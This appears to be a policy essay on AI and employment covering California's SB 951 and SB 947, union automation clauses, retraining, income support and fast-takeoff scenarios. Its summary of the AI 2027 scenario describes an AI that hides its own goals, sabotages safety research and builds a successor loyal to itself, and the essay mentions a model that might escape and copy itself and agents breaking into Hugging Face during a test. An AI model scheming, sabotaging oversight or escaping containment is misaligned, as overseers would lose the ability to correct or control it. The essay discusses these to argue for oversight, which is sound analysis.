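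Higher interest rates could also have reduced hiring, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the claim that AI is responsible, though they were responding to an earlier version of the study, which reported a 16% decline. Other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Those falls began in 2022, but ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of that year, so something else must explain any that started before its release.

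AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody can say how much. How the gap arose may matter more for worker protection than its exact size. Most protections start when somebody loses a job, so they don't help a 23-year-old whom nobody hires.

### Notice of layoffs

Advance notice of job losses is the mildest form of worker protection and one of the easiest to pass into law. California already required employers at sites with 75 or more workers to give 60 days' notice before closing, moving far away or laying off at least 50 people within 30 days. On September 30, 2026, Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 951, which requires the notice to include more information.

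From January 2027, an employer must state at the top of the notice if automation wholly or substantially caused the layoffs. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) also requires the employer to give the number of jobs affected, their occupations and locations, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of technology. The state's Employment Development Department will publish a summary every quarter.

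The law leaves out small workplaces, employees with less than six months on the job and many seasonal workers. It also leaves out small layoffs, so an employer that dismissed 40 people every 31 days could lay off more than 400 in a year without having to send a notice under this law. The employer also initially decides whether automation was a substantial cause of a layoff, and it may have reasons to deny or exaggerate automation's role.

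The bill was originally much stronger. According to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, it required 90 days' notice if at least 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer, would lose their jobs. Earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) also required larger employers to give affected workers the first chance at other positions, and barred employers from discharging those workers during the notice period without a substantiated reason. The legislature removed all of these requirements.

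It also removed a duty to report when AI led an employer to stop hiring for a job permanently. That duty would have been the part most relevant to young workers. In an analysis, the California State Assembly had pointed out that lawmakers lacked reliable data on AI's role in both layoffs and hiring freezes, but the final law will produce regular data only on layoffs. The Employment Development Department must report on hiring once, by January 2028. That report has to include only one of four items listed in the law, so it could be just a summary of existing research.

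### Human review of dismissals

Newsom signed a second law the same day, Senate Bill 947, which limits how employers use software to manage the workers they keep. From July 2027, an employer may not discipline or dismiss somebody solely because of an automated system's output. If the employer relies mainly on the system, a person has to confirm the decision with supporting evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer must give the worker written notice, and the worker can ask for a description of the data the system used. The penalty is $500 per violation, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

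The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If a reviewer checks the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag to dismiss them.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill with the same nickname, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in October 2025. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, HR Dive reported. The 2025 bill covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The 2026 law covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees, so it offers little to job applicants rejected by AI.

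The law also addresses unfair dismissal, not automation. If a company's managers study the costs and decide to replace 300 clerks with software, they have complied with the law because they made the decision themselves.

### Bargaining over new technology

A union contract can restrict the technology itself, which neither California law does. In October 2024, American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days. They returned to work after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, but the truce depended on the two sides reaching a separate agreement on automation by January 15, according to Fortune (2025). The union was especially worried about semi-automated cranes.

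The resulting contract runs until September 30, 2030. The union told Supply Chain Dive that employers must consult it much earlier when they plan to buy equipment or software, and may not introduce fully automated terminals or equipment during the contract. "Fully automated" means without any human interaction, so semi-automated cranes are still possible. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports that employers can introduce limited automation if they guarantee union jobs. The union had earlier rejected even semi-automation, as The Maritime Executive notes, so both sides made concessions.

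This is stronger protection than a notice, but it covers only the union's members, not the drivers who collect containers from the port. Dockworkers also have unusual power, because shipping companies lose money quickly when nobody unloads their ships. A customer service team that went on strike might only encourage its employer to automate sooner.

Film and television writers won their first AI protections in 2023, after a strike, including a requirement that companies tell writers when material they provide contains AI-generated text. Their new contract keeps these protections until May 2030. It also requires a company to notify the union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, according to WGA. This provision doesn't give writers a veto or guarantee them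 a fee. Members still approved the contract by 90% to 10%, as WGA (2026) reported, and its main gains were in health insurance.

The actors' 2026 contract goes further, allowing producers to use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or a digital copy of one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Union leaders expect this to keep AI performers rare. But the test will become easier to pass as the technology improves, unlike the ban on fully automated terminals, which stays equally strict until it expires.

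Union contracts with fixed terms suit gradual automation fairly well, because each new contract lets both sides respond to what the technology did during the last one, much as regulators revise safety rules after a trial. But people who might have entered the industry have no vote on the contract. A union can protect all its current members while employers hire nobody to replace those who retire.

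### Retraining and wage insurance

Notices and contracts mostly delay job losses or make them more orderly. People who lose their jobs need another way to earn a living, and the usual answer is retraining. Workers normally qualify when they lose a job, and retraining works best for those who have the time and money to study and enough working years left to make it worthwhile.

A gradual path makes this much easier to organise. In the two-year example, the colleges would need 50,000 places a year, more than three times what they have, to leave nobody waiting. They would need almost none of those places afterwards. Doubling their capacity would still leave 40,000 people waiting after two years. In the ten-year case, they could manage with the teachers they already have.

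California's layoff notices do little to connect workers with this kind of help. An employer must say whether it will arrange services, such as an orientation session from a local workforce board, but it can decline to do so. Retraining also depends on knowing which jobs will last. A two-year course could prepare people for work that AI learns to do before they graduate.

Wage insurance covers part of the lost pay, for a limited time, when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. Suppose an accounts clerk loses a $60,000 job and finds one that pays $40,000. A scheme that pays half the difference for two years would give the clerk $10,000 a year. In Levy Yeyati's model, people leave the labour force partly because the remaining jobs pay too little, so wage insurance should persuade more of them to stay. It would also bring more workers into those jobs and push wages down further, which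 would make the scheme more expensive.

Wage insurance pays only once somebody finds work, so people who can't find any get nothing. Graduates with no previous wage to insure get nothing either. A government would also have to decide whether to cover every displaced worker or only those displaced by AI. The second option looks cheaper, but a benefits office will struggle to tell whether AI caused a particular worker's job loss if economists with millions of payroll records can't separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates.

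### Income that does not depend on work

A government could avoid these disputes by paying people whether or not they have ever had a job. The payment would reach the laid-off clerk, the contractor and the graduate, and none of them would have to prove that automation was the reason they lacked work. It is the only protection discussed here that would still work if most people could no longer earn a living from wages.

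Paying every adult $1,000 a month would be difficult because of the cost, which would be $2.4 trillion a year in a country with 200 million adults. The payments would be modest compared with a typical salary, so a clerk who lost a job paying $60,000 a year would still be much poorer. They also wouldn't replace the training and contacts that people get from a first job.

A slow takeoff would let a government begin with a small payment and raise it as automation increased output and tax revenue. Taxes would also have to change, because a state that relies on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed support. Neither California law does anything like this. They were much easier to pass because they require employers to provide information and follow procedures, not to support people financially.

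### Whether gradual losses produce protection

The first job losses could alarm people into demanding protection before larger losses arrive. Events in California partly support this hopeful view. The California Legislature lists the California Federation of Labor Unions as the source of Senate Bill 951, which lawmakers considered while more employers were naming AI as a reason for layoffs. In May 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to study AI's effects on jobs but put no new duties on private employers, according to Barnes & Thornburg. He later signed the worker laws a few weeks before the midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

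The governor had vetoed a bill on the same subject a year earlier, so the politics had become more favorable. But lawmakers got the second bill signed by narrowing it, and they removed nearly every provision of Senate Bill 951 that would have cost employers much. Visible job losses seem to have led lawmakers to take up worker protection, but not to pass strong protections.

Many job losses may never become visible. Suppose 8% of a company's clerks leave each year and the company stops replacing them. If it started with 1,000 clerks, about 434 would remain after ten years. It would have cut more than half of the jobs without dismissing anybody, so it would have sent no layoff notices and given no worker a reason to appeal or strike.

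This is a benefit of slow change for the clerks who stayed, and it required no new law. The people who lost out were those the company would otherwise have hired, and they don't know who they are. Such losses can be gradual. In the ADP figures, a fall of 11% in 43 months is about 0.27% a month, so an employer with 100 young workers in exposed jobs would lose one roughly every four months.

The missing jobs are also spread across many occupations. The Teamsters could sue California over driverless trucks because they knew which machines threatened which members, but no union represents everyone who might have become a junior programmer or a customer service agent. Young people who can't find work may blame the economy or themselves. They could still vote for better unemployment support or cheaper training, which would help whatever the cause. But they would have less reason to demand protection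 from AI.

Sudden disruption has sometimes brought a faster response. When Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913 and 1914, output per worker tripled within eighteen months, but so many workers quit that annual turnover reached 370%. Levy Yeyati recounts that Ford then more than doubled wages. Ford still needed workers to run the line, which gave him a reason to raise pay that an employer doesn't have once software has replaced its staff.

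Experts can also warn of a problem before most voters notice it. On July 13, 2026, more than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, published a short statement, "We Must Act Now". The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. AP reported that they warned of "large-scale job displacement" but also described possible large gains in living standards.

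A month later, Brynjolfsson's own study found no widespread job losses. This is consistent with the statement, which was about what more powerful systems might do. The signatories asked economists, governments and technology companies to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" (quoted in HR Brew's *Get a move on!*), but they did not claim to know what would happen. Korinek told Lichtenberg (2026) that "we are driving in the fog". UVA Darden (2026), at Korinek's university, called the statement one contribution to an unsettled debate.

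If the signatories are right about the uncertainty, tying protection to particular occupations is risky because nobody knows which ones will need it. Training places and income support are safer because they can help people from any occupation, but they cost far more than a notice and take longer to set up. Governments would have to start paying for them while total employment still looked healthy.

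If California's report on AI and hiring arrives in January 2028, the legislature could pass a law that year that takes effect in January 2029. The gap for young workers grew by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no forecast, but if the gap kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 30% before the first rule on hiring applied.

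## What happens to rules and worker protection in a fast takeoff

California's legislature is unlikely to have a rule on AI and hiring in force before 2029, but in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI is far better than people at every mental task by December 2027. Its five authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Second Thoughts considers it the most detailed published account of a rapid AI transformation, so it is a useful test of how rules and worker protection would cope with a fast takeoff.

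### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster with AI's help than its staff could alone. By March 2027, it runs 200,000 copies of an AI that can do any of its engineers' coding. Together they equal 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working 30 times as fast. Progress speeds up only fourfold, because experiments need computing power and each extra programmer adds less than the last.

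The AI Futures Project gives these milestones:

| 2027 | What the best AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| March | All coding for AI research | 4 times |
| August | All mental work in AI research | 25 times |
| November | AI research, far better than any person | 250 times |
| December | Every mental task, far better than any person | 2,000 times |

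OpenBrain's algorithmic research runs at 10 times the ordinary pace in June and about 50 times in September. If each rate holds until the next one is given, OpenBrain does about nine years of ordinary algorithmic research in the seven months from March to September.

The September model, Agent-4, has goals of its own and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. An older model detects that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. In October, somebody leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind.

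The committee sees the same evidence in both endings, but two of its ten members vote differently. In one ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4, the successor becomes a trusted adviser to the American government, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker AI whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the first ending, and people survive.

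### How well the forecast has held up

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for these events, but their median dates were somewhat later. Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The authors also thought the progress they described for 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

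In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the project's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but AI had sped up research less than predicted. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

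At 65% of the original pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would move the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding was 2029, followed by a takeoff of about a year. His co-author Eli Lifland expected automated coding in the early 2030s and a takeoff of about two years. An earlier revision, described in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, put superintelligence in 2034.

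The 65% figure is less precise than it looks. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which the authors did not want to weight so heavily. The grade also covers only 2025. In the scenario, AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration by September, so that prediction remains open.

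### Corrections that arrive too late

Suppose lawmakers began to respond in mid-March 2027, just after OpenBrain automated coding, and took as long as real governments have taken on recent measures. The table shows what they would find when they finished, in the ending where OpenBrain continues. The last row uses the length of a typical course instead of the time taken by a law.

| Measure | Time needed | Ready by | Situation by then |
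|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | 11 weeks | End of May 2027 | Research is about to reach 10 times its normal speed |
| California's layoff notices, signature to start | 13 weeks | June 2027 | AI does most of OpenBrain's research |
| New York's RAISE Act, signature to start | 54 weeks | March 2028 | Senior officials rely on a superintelligence |
| Illinois audits, signature to start | 78 weeks | September 2028 | The superintelligence runs much of the economy |
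| Two-year retraining course | 104 weeks | March 2029 | Factories make more than a million robots a month |

In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their own future. Only the accord and the layoff notices would be ready before then. The accord is voluntary, and the notices only give workers the reason they are losing their jobs.

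Even this timeline is generous, because the public doesn't know in March what OpenBrain has. In July, OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of its March model. Competitors who can't match it demand immediate regulation, but by then the company has the president's support. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October. If negotiations began in the middle of that month and took 11 weeks, they would finish around New Year.

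In a somewhat slower takeoff, lasting two years as in the revised estimate, lawmakers who began at the first sign could have the New York and Illinois measures working before it ended. Real lawmakers have already begun. The Illinois audits are due to start in January 2028, which is a month after superintelligence in the original scenario but several months before the takeoff starts on the revised dates.

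In the scenario, junior programmers already struggle to find work in late 2026. OpenBrain then keeps its best models to itself, which delays further job losses. When it releases the cheaper model in July 2027, companies almost stop hiring programmers. The White House responds in August with job training and unemployment insurance, but retraining may not keep up with rapid job losses. In the previous section's example, if all 100,000 people lost their jobs within one year, the colleges would have retrained only 15,000 of them by the end of it, possibly for work that AI could do by then.

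Income support comes fairly quickly in both endings. When the committee slows down, Congress pays displaced workers much as it paid people during the COVID pandemic, and by May 2028 both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. When OpenBrain continues, tax revenue soars and the superintelligence manages the change so well that people are happy to be replaced. This second outcome is more an assumption the plot depends on than a forecast backed by evidence, since a contented public is unlikely to stop the AI. Still, it suggests that people could receive generous payments while completely losing control of AI, so a government that judged its success by workers' welfare could miss the larger failure.

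### When the strongest systems stay inside the company

Regulators in the scenario are late partly because of internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own AI system before or without releasing it. In January 2027, OpenBrain finds that its newest model might be able to escape and copy itself. It cites this danger as a reason not to sell the model, which it also wants for its own research. Only the company's leaders, the immediate team, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what the model can do.

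OpenBrain had already agreed to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release to outsiders, so the institute learns nothing about a model that only OpenBrain uses. The company gives outside evaluators the cheaper July model one week before its release. By then the full version has been doing research for about four months, long enough at the scenario's speeds to make almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

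Gradual regulation relies on outsiders noticing problems. Customers complain, journalists try to make products fail, injured people sue, and economists examine payrolls. A model with no customers produces none of this evidence. A developer that keeps its newest models internal is like a car company that shows the DMV a five-year-old car while driving its newest ones on private land. But driving on private land keeps other drivers safe, while testing a model internally can still harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test.

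Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of a sudden gain in capability is the share of AI research done by AI. They think laboratories are best placed to measure this share, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be much less reliable. They suggest common standards or an agreement to share the information, because a company that published an alarming figure might attract regulators while its silent competitors did not.

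Competition could keep the gap between private and public models small. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its competitors, but its authors' grading put the real lead among American companies at no more than two months. A company with such a short lead loses customers if it holds back a good model for long. The same competitive pressure makes it harder to pause. The pressure to release models could weaken if an AI became worth more to its owner as a researcher than as a product, because each copy answering customers' questions would use chips that could be running experiments.

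### Fast laboratories and a slow economy

Laboratories might move as quickly as OpenBrain while hospitals, schools and most firms changed at their usual pace. This combination fits the evidence in earlier sections better than uniformly fast or slow change, since AI research has few of the obstacles that slow other industries. Second Thoughts contrasts *AI 2027*, in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress needs feedback from use, but each could be right about a different part of the economy.

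Most worker protection would survive in this mixed case, because an employer has to install a machine before it can replace anybody. Unions could still renegotiate every few years, and colleges could still train people at a manageable rate. Workers in physical jobs would have the most time. In the slower ending of the scenario, converting a tenth of American car factories would yield perhaps 100,000 robots a month. If each robot did the work of three people because it never slept, a year's production could replace 3.6 million workers, a little over 2% of the American workforce. But the scenario projects production of a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, enough to replace over 20% of the workforce a year.

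Rules for particular products would also remain in force. A hospital could still refuse an unproven diagnostic tool, and the DMV could still keep a car off the freeway. Even in the scenario's most extreme year, new medicines have to wait for approval by the Food and Drug Administration.

Safety rules for the strongest models would fare much worse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep AI under control because badly controlled products make too many mistakes to be worth buying. That is reasonable for products sold to customers, but a laboratory can tolerate an AI that occasionally lies if it also makes research ten times as fast. Their technical suggestions, such as limiting what an AI can access and having simpler AIs monitor it, could also work inside a laboratory. In *AI 2027*, a weaker AI does catch Agent-4, but the evidence then goes to people who have strong reasons to continue.

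While an AI model is used only inside a laboratory, the only safeguards that work are those that don't depend on customers. An inspector can read the records of an unreleased model, and an employee can report a danger before it causes an accident. In AI 2027, the public learns about Agent-4 only because someone leaks a memo, which is a good argument for protecting whistleblowers.

Slow adoption could also end abruptly if a change in the law or a single product that was much easier to use removed the barriers. Workers would then face something close to a fast takeoff, although they would have had years of warning.

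### What speed itself costs

Cunningham and colleagues argue that some downsides of AI depend on how quickly it improves as well as how far. Faster improvement may raise the cost of moving workers between industries. Regulators, courts and democratic procedures may fall behind, and political leaders could temporarily gain much more power, which they might use to take control of institutions. A small technical lead could give one company or country far more power than its rivals. Researchers would also have less time to find and correct AI systems with the wrong goals.

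To illustrate the harm to workers, they mention the China shock, the sharp rise in Chinese imports that hurt many American manufacturing areas in the 2000s. They cautiously present this as something "some economists argue" and don't develop the comparison. It supports the claim that adjustment is slow, since employment in the affected areas stayed low for more than a decade. It is weaker evidence that speed caused the harm, because the losses were also concentrated in particular towns, and nobody can observe how those towns would have fared if they had lost the same number of jobs over forty years.

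AI's effects would probably be less concentrated in a few towns than those of Chinese imports, so fewer places would lose their main employer, and some workers could find other jobs nearby. But Chinese factories did not compete with most American service workers, so a laid-off furniture maker could hope to retrain as a nurse or an accounts clerk. In a fast takeoff, AI might take over the clerk's job before the furniture maker had finished retraining. The China shock therefore gives good reason to expect lasting damage from rapid job losses, but it can't be used to estimate how large that damage would be.

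### What to agree beforehand

If there is no time to learn from accidents, governments have to decide in advance what would make them act. Sarma and colleagues recommend contingency plans with concrete triggers. For example, governments might revise their assumptions once AI can complete a several-week software project by itself, or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues also recommend much more frequent monitoring, because annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s.

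A legislature could attach legal duties to triggers like these. For example, a law passed now could require a company that crosses the 50% line to admit inspectors within a week and stop training larger models until the inspectors report. Legislators would have debated the details beforehand, so the response would take days instead of a year.

The difficulty is deciding who measures the 50%. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads kept rising as it did between February and August 2026, it would pass 50% in February 2027. But that share is the company's own estimate, and leading the work isn't the same as having "substantially automated" it. A company facing an expensive duty at 50% would also have a strong incentive to report a figure just below that.

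Outside evaluators working inside the company would make such counting harder. They also distinguish the better ending of *AI 2027*, where they increase OpenBrain's safety expertise fivefold and have less reason to trust its earlier conclusions. They isolate saved copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and question each one about the same research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another, and the researchers soon have enough evidence to shut the model down. The method is plausible, but its success here is fictional. In reality, evaluators would also need the right to publish what they found or the power to stop the work. If their access depends on the company's goodwill, the company can end it when they become inconvenient.

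Agreements to slow down need a way to detect cheating. The simplest method the AI Futures Project considers is to switch off the chips and let foreign inspectors check. A hidden data centre with 5% of a country's former computing power could then do research at about 5% of the former speed. Switching everything off is very expensive, so governments might instead fit chips with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are doing. The obstacle in the scenario is political. China asks for a pause while it is behind, and America refuses because it is ahead.

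The same group has since published its own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. The extra decade would go towards making AI safe and spreading its power widely. But the plan would still involve economic growth "roughly doubling every year", so workers would get much less time than safety researchers.

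Income support is easier to prepare because it doesn't require anybody to understand the AI. A law could start payments automatically when the share of adults in work fell by two percentage points within six months, whatever the reason. In a country with 200 million adults, that would be four million people. Paying each of them $2,000 a month would cost $96 billion a year, compared with $2.4 trillion to pay every adult $1,000 a month. The cost would rise as more people lost work. An ordinary recession would sometimes trigger the payments, but people who lose their jobs in a recession need money too. A government would still have to decide how to identify graduates who would otherwise have found work, and how to fund the payments if wage tax revenue collapsed.

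### Proposals to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed some of these arrangements in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit them, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

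The first step is easy for one company to take alone, and it costs little unless the evaluators find something. The second is much harder because every company gains if all of them slow down, but each gains more if only its competitors do. Companies that agreed to delay their products might also need protection from competition law, so a government would probably have to approve the arrangement.

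Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can act alone when it finds a fault, as OpenAI and Anthropic also did in 2026. But a company that is less than two months ahead can't delay many times without losing its lead, and it won't delay a model over a fault that nobody has found.

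President Trump objected to any slowdown, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. The usual argument for this view is that a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses its lead within two months of slowing down, and it recovers only because the president forces five American competitors to stop and sell it most of their computing power. The objection is therefore strong against a pause by one country, but it doesn't apply to outside evaluators, who need not slow anybody down until they find a problem.

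### The case against writing rules early

A rule for a system that nobody has seen may target the wrong thing. *AI 2027* was based on more careful thought about AI progress than most legislators will give it, yet by its own team's grading it was wrong about the pace by a third within a year. A law that took effect on the dates in its scenario would have come too soon. This favours triggers based on what AI can do over fixed dates, but those triggers also go out of date. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests of AI often become too easy within two years of release, so a law that named a particular test might soon apply to every model or to none that mattered.

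Early rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Amodei and Altman run two of the leading AI labs, and limiting how fast everyone can develop AI would make it harder for a newcomer to overtake them. Large companies can also pay for audits and lawyers more easily. *AI 2027* contains two similar warnings. In its scenario, companies ask for regulation in July 2027 because they are losing, and a later government rescue leaves one company with half of the world's computing power for AI.

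A lawmaker can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as Illinois does. Basing the exemption on capability instead of revenue would be safer, but it would bring back the problem of measuring capability.

These objections matter more for rules that would do more harm if they proved mistaken. If a government requires companies to keep records, protect whistleblowers and admit inspectors, and the danger never appears, it has wasted some money and can repeal the rules. A mistaken ban on training larger models could delay useful medicines by years or give a foreign competitor the lead. It therefore makes sense to require access and information now, and to reserve compulsory pauses for thresholds that very few models would cross. The law could also make those pauses expire after a few months unless the legislature renewed them, which would limit the damage from a badly chosen threshold.

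## Whether gradual steps lead to full automation and who is in control

A country could write good rules at every stage of a slow takeoff and still end up with machines doing all the work. People who predict this usually assume that machines will become able to do every economically valuable task as well and as cheaply as people, that employers will then use them for every task, and that people will have chosen the result. Each of these claims could be true without the next. Machines might be able to decide court cases while the law still required a human judge. Companies might replace nearly all their staff, one department at a time, even though most voters never wanted a country without jobs.

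The claim about ability depends on whether human work has a hardest task. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024), divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. If there is a hardest task, growing computing power will eventually be enough for all of them; otherwise, some will always remain for people. The human brain has limited computing power, which suggests that there is a hardest task.

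New occupations may not change this. Writing instructions for chatbots became a job only recently, but it consists of old tasks, such as deciding what you want, reading an answer and judging whether to try again. Korinek and Suh assume that all new jobs combine old tasks in this way. If they are right, a machine that can do every small task can also do jobs nobody has invented yet, so the new work created by earlier technologies gives little reason to expect that people will still be needed. But some work is valuable partly because a person does it, and more computing power doesn't remove that obstacle to automation.

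### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose a consultant takes ten hours to write a report, and AI learns to do nine of those hours' work instantly. The report now takes one hour, so the consultant works ten times as fast. As with programming, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the original work that people still do

If people still do half of the work, automation can speed it up by at most 2 times. If they do a tenth, the limit is 10 times, and if they do a hundredth, it is 100 times. Automating the first half of a job therefore at most doubles its speed, while going from 90% to 99% automation can make it up to ten times faster. An economy could grow modestly for years while AI took over most tasks, then speed up sharply when it took over the last few.

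In the meantime, the remaining human work can become more valuable. If the consultant used to charge $500 for a report that took ten hours, each hour brought in $50. If AI does nine of those hours and the price falls to $100, the remaining hour brings in $100. The consultant's pay can double as long as customers want about ten times as many reports. Once AI can do the last hour too, nobody will pay a consultant much more than the AI costs.

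The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that humans still do weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. For example, if software makes up 2% of the economy, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that Jones reaches this conclusion while accepting that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

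History gives his view some support. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and his colleague Chris Tonetti, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. Their preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), estimates that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. At that rate, a machine's advantage over a person doubles about every 23 years. The economy gains mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines.

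Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but expect machines to take them over sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, and predicts at least 30%. Output would double in less than six years at 13% and in less than three at 30%, so only the 30% rate would be faster than the four-year doubling in Christiano's measure of takeoff. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which runaway growth can occur despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Past data can't settle the disagreement, because no earlier machine could have taken over most of the weak links within a few years.

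Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because a factory needs every link in its chain to work, while an attacker only has to break one. An AI that surpassed people only at software would do little for economic growth, but it could help somebody hack the financial system.

### When wages rise and when they fall

Korinek and Suh's model shows how automation can first raise wages and then destroy them. In their numerical example, machines and people depend heavily on each other's work, and output is:

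output = A ÷ [m² ÷ K + (1 − m)² ÷ L]

Here m is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of machinery and other capital, L is the number of workers and A is the general level of technology. The wage is the extra output that one more worker adds. The formula holds while workers are scarce. Once m ÷ (1 − m) exceeds K ÷ L, there are too few tasks that only people can do to occupy everybody, so some people have to do tasks that machines also do. Competition then pushes everyone's pay down to what an equivalent machine earns for its owner.

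The example starts with machines able to do about 60% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital for each worker. Putting other values into the formula gives these wages, with the starting wage set at 100:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Starting capital | Twice as much capital | Ten times as much capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 143 | 202 |
| 80% | 44 | 118 | 488 |
| 90% | 35 | 37 | 465 |
| 100% | 35 | 35 | 35 |

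Wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If machines become able to do 80% of tasks before anyone builds more machines, pay falls by more than half. If capital doubles in the same period, pay rises by 18%. If automation reached 90% of tasks and capital grew tenfold, workers would earn more than four times their original pay. Automating the last 10% would then cut their pay by 92%, and no amount of investment could prevent it.

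Korinek and Suh simulated four paths:

| Path | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They grow about as fast as output, at roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
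| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then slow progress | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

On the last path, wages collapse even though machines never learn to do everything, so a sharp fall in pay would not prove to a government that human work was ending. Rising pay would not prove that human work was safe, either. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the four paths, stresses that the outcome depends on how complex human tasks are and how quickly AI improves. Nobody knows how complex the tasks are, and forecasters disagree widely about how quickly AI will improve.

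The table assumes that technology otherwise stands still. If AI also automates research, A rises, and workers could eventually become richer even after full automation. If land or minerals are scarce, wages can instead collapse, even if some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but don't combine them in one model. Their results are therefore a poor guide to living standards after full automation. They are a better guide to who would receive the income, because labour's share shrinks towards zero as machines multiply, even if each worker's pay is rising.

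### A period that looks normal

In *AI & Jobs*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects automation to come in two phases. He argues that AI will at first resemble earlier labour-saving machines. It will do some tasks better than people, who will move to other tasks or supervise the AI, and cheaper products will create demand for more work. The second phase will begin when AI systems can run whole lines of business without people, in so many fields that displaced workers have nowhere to go.

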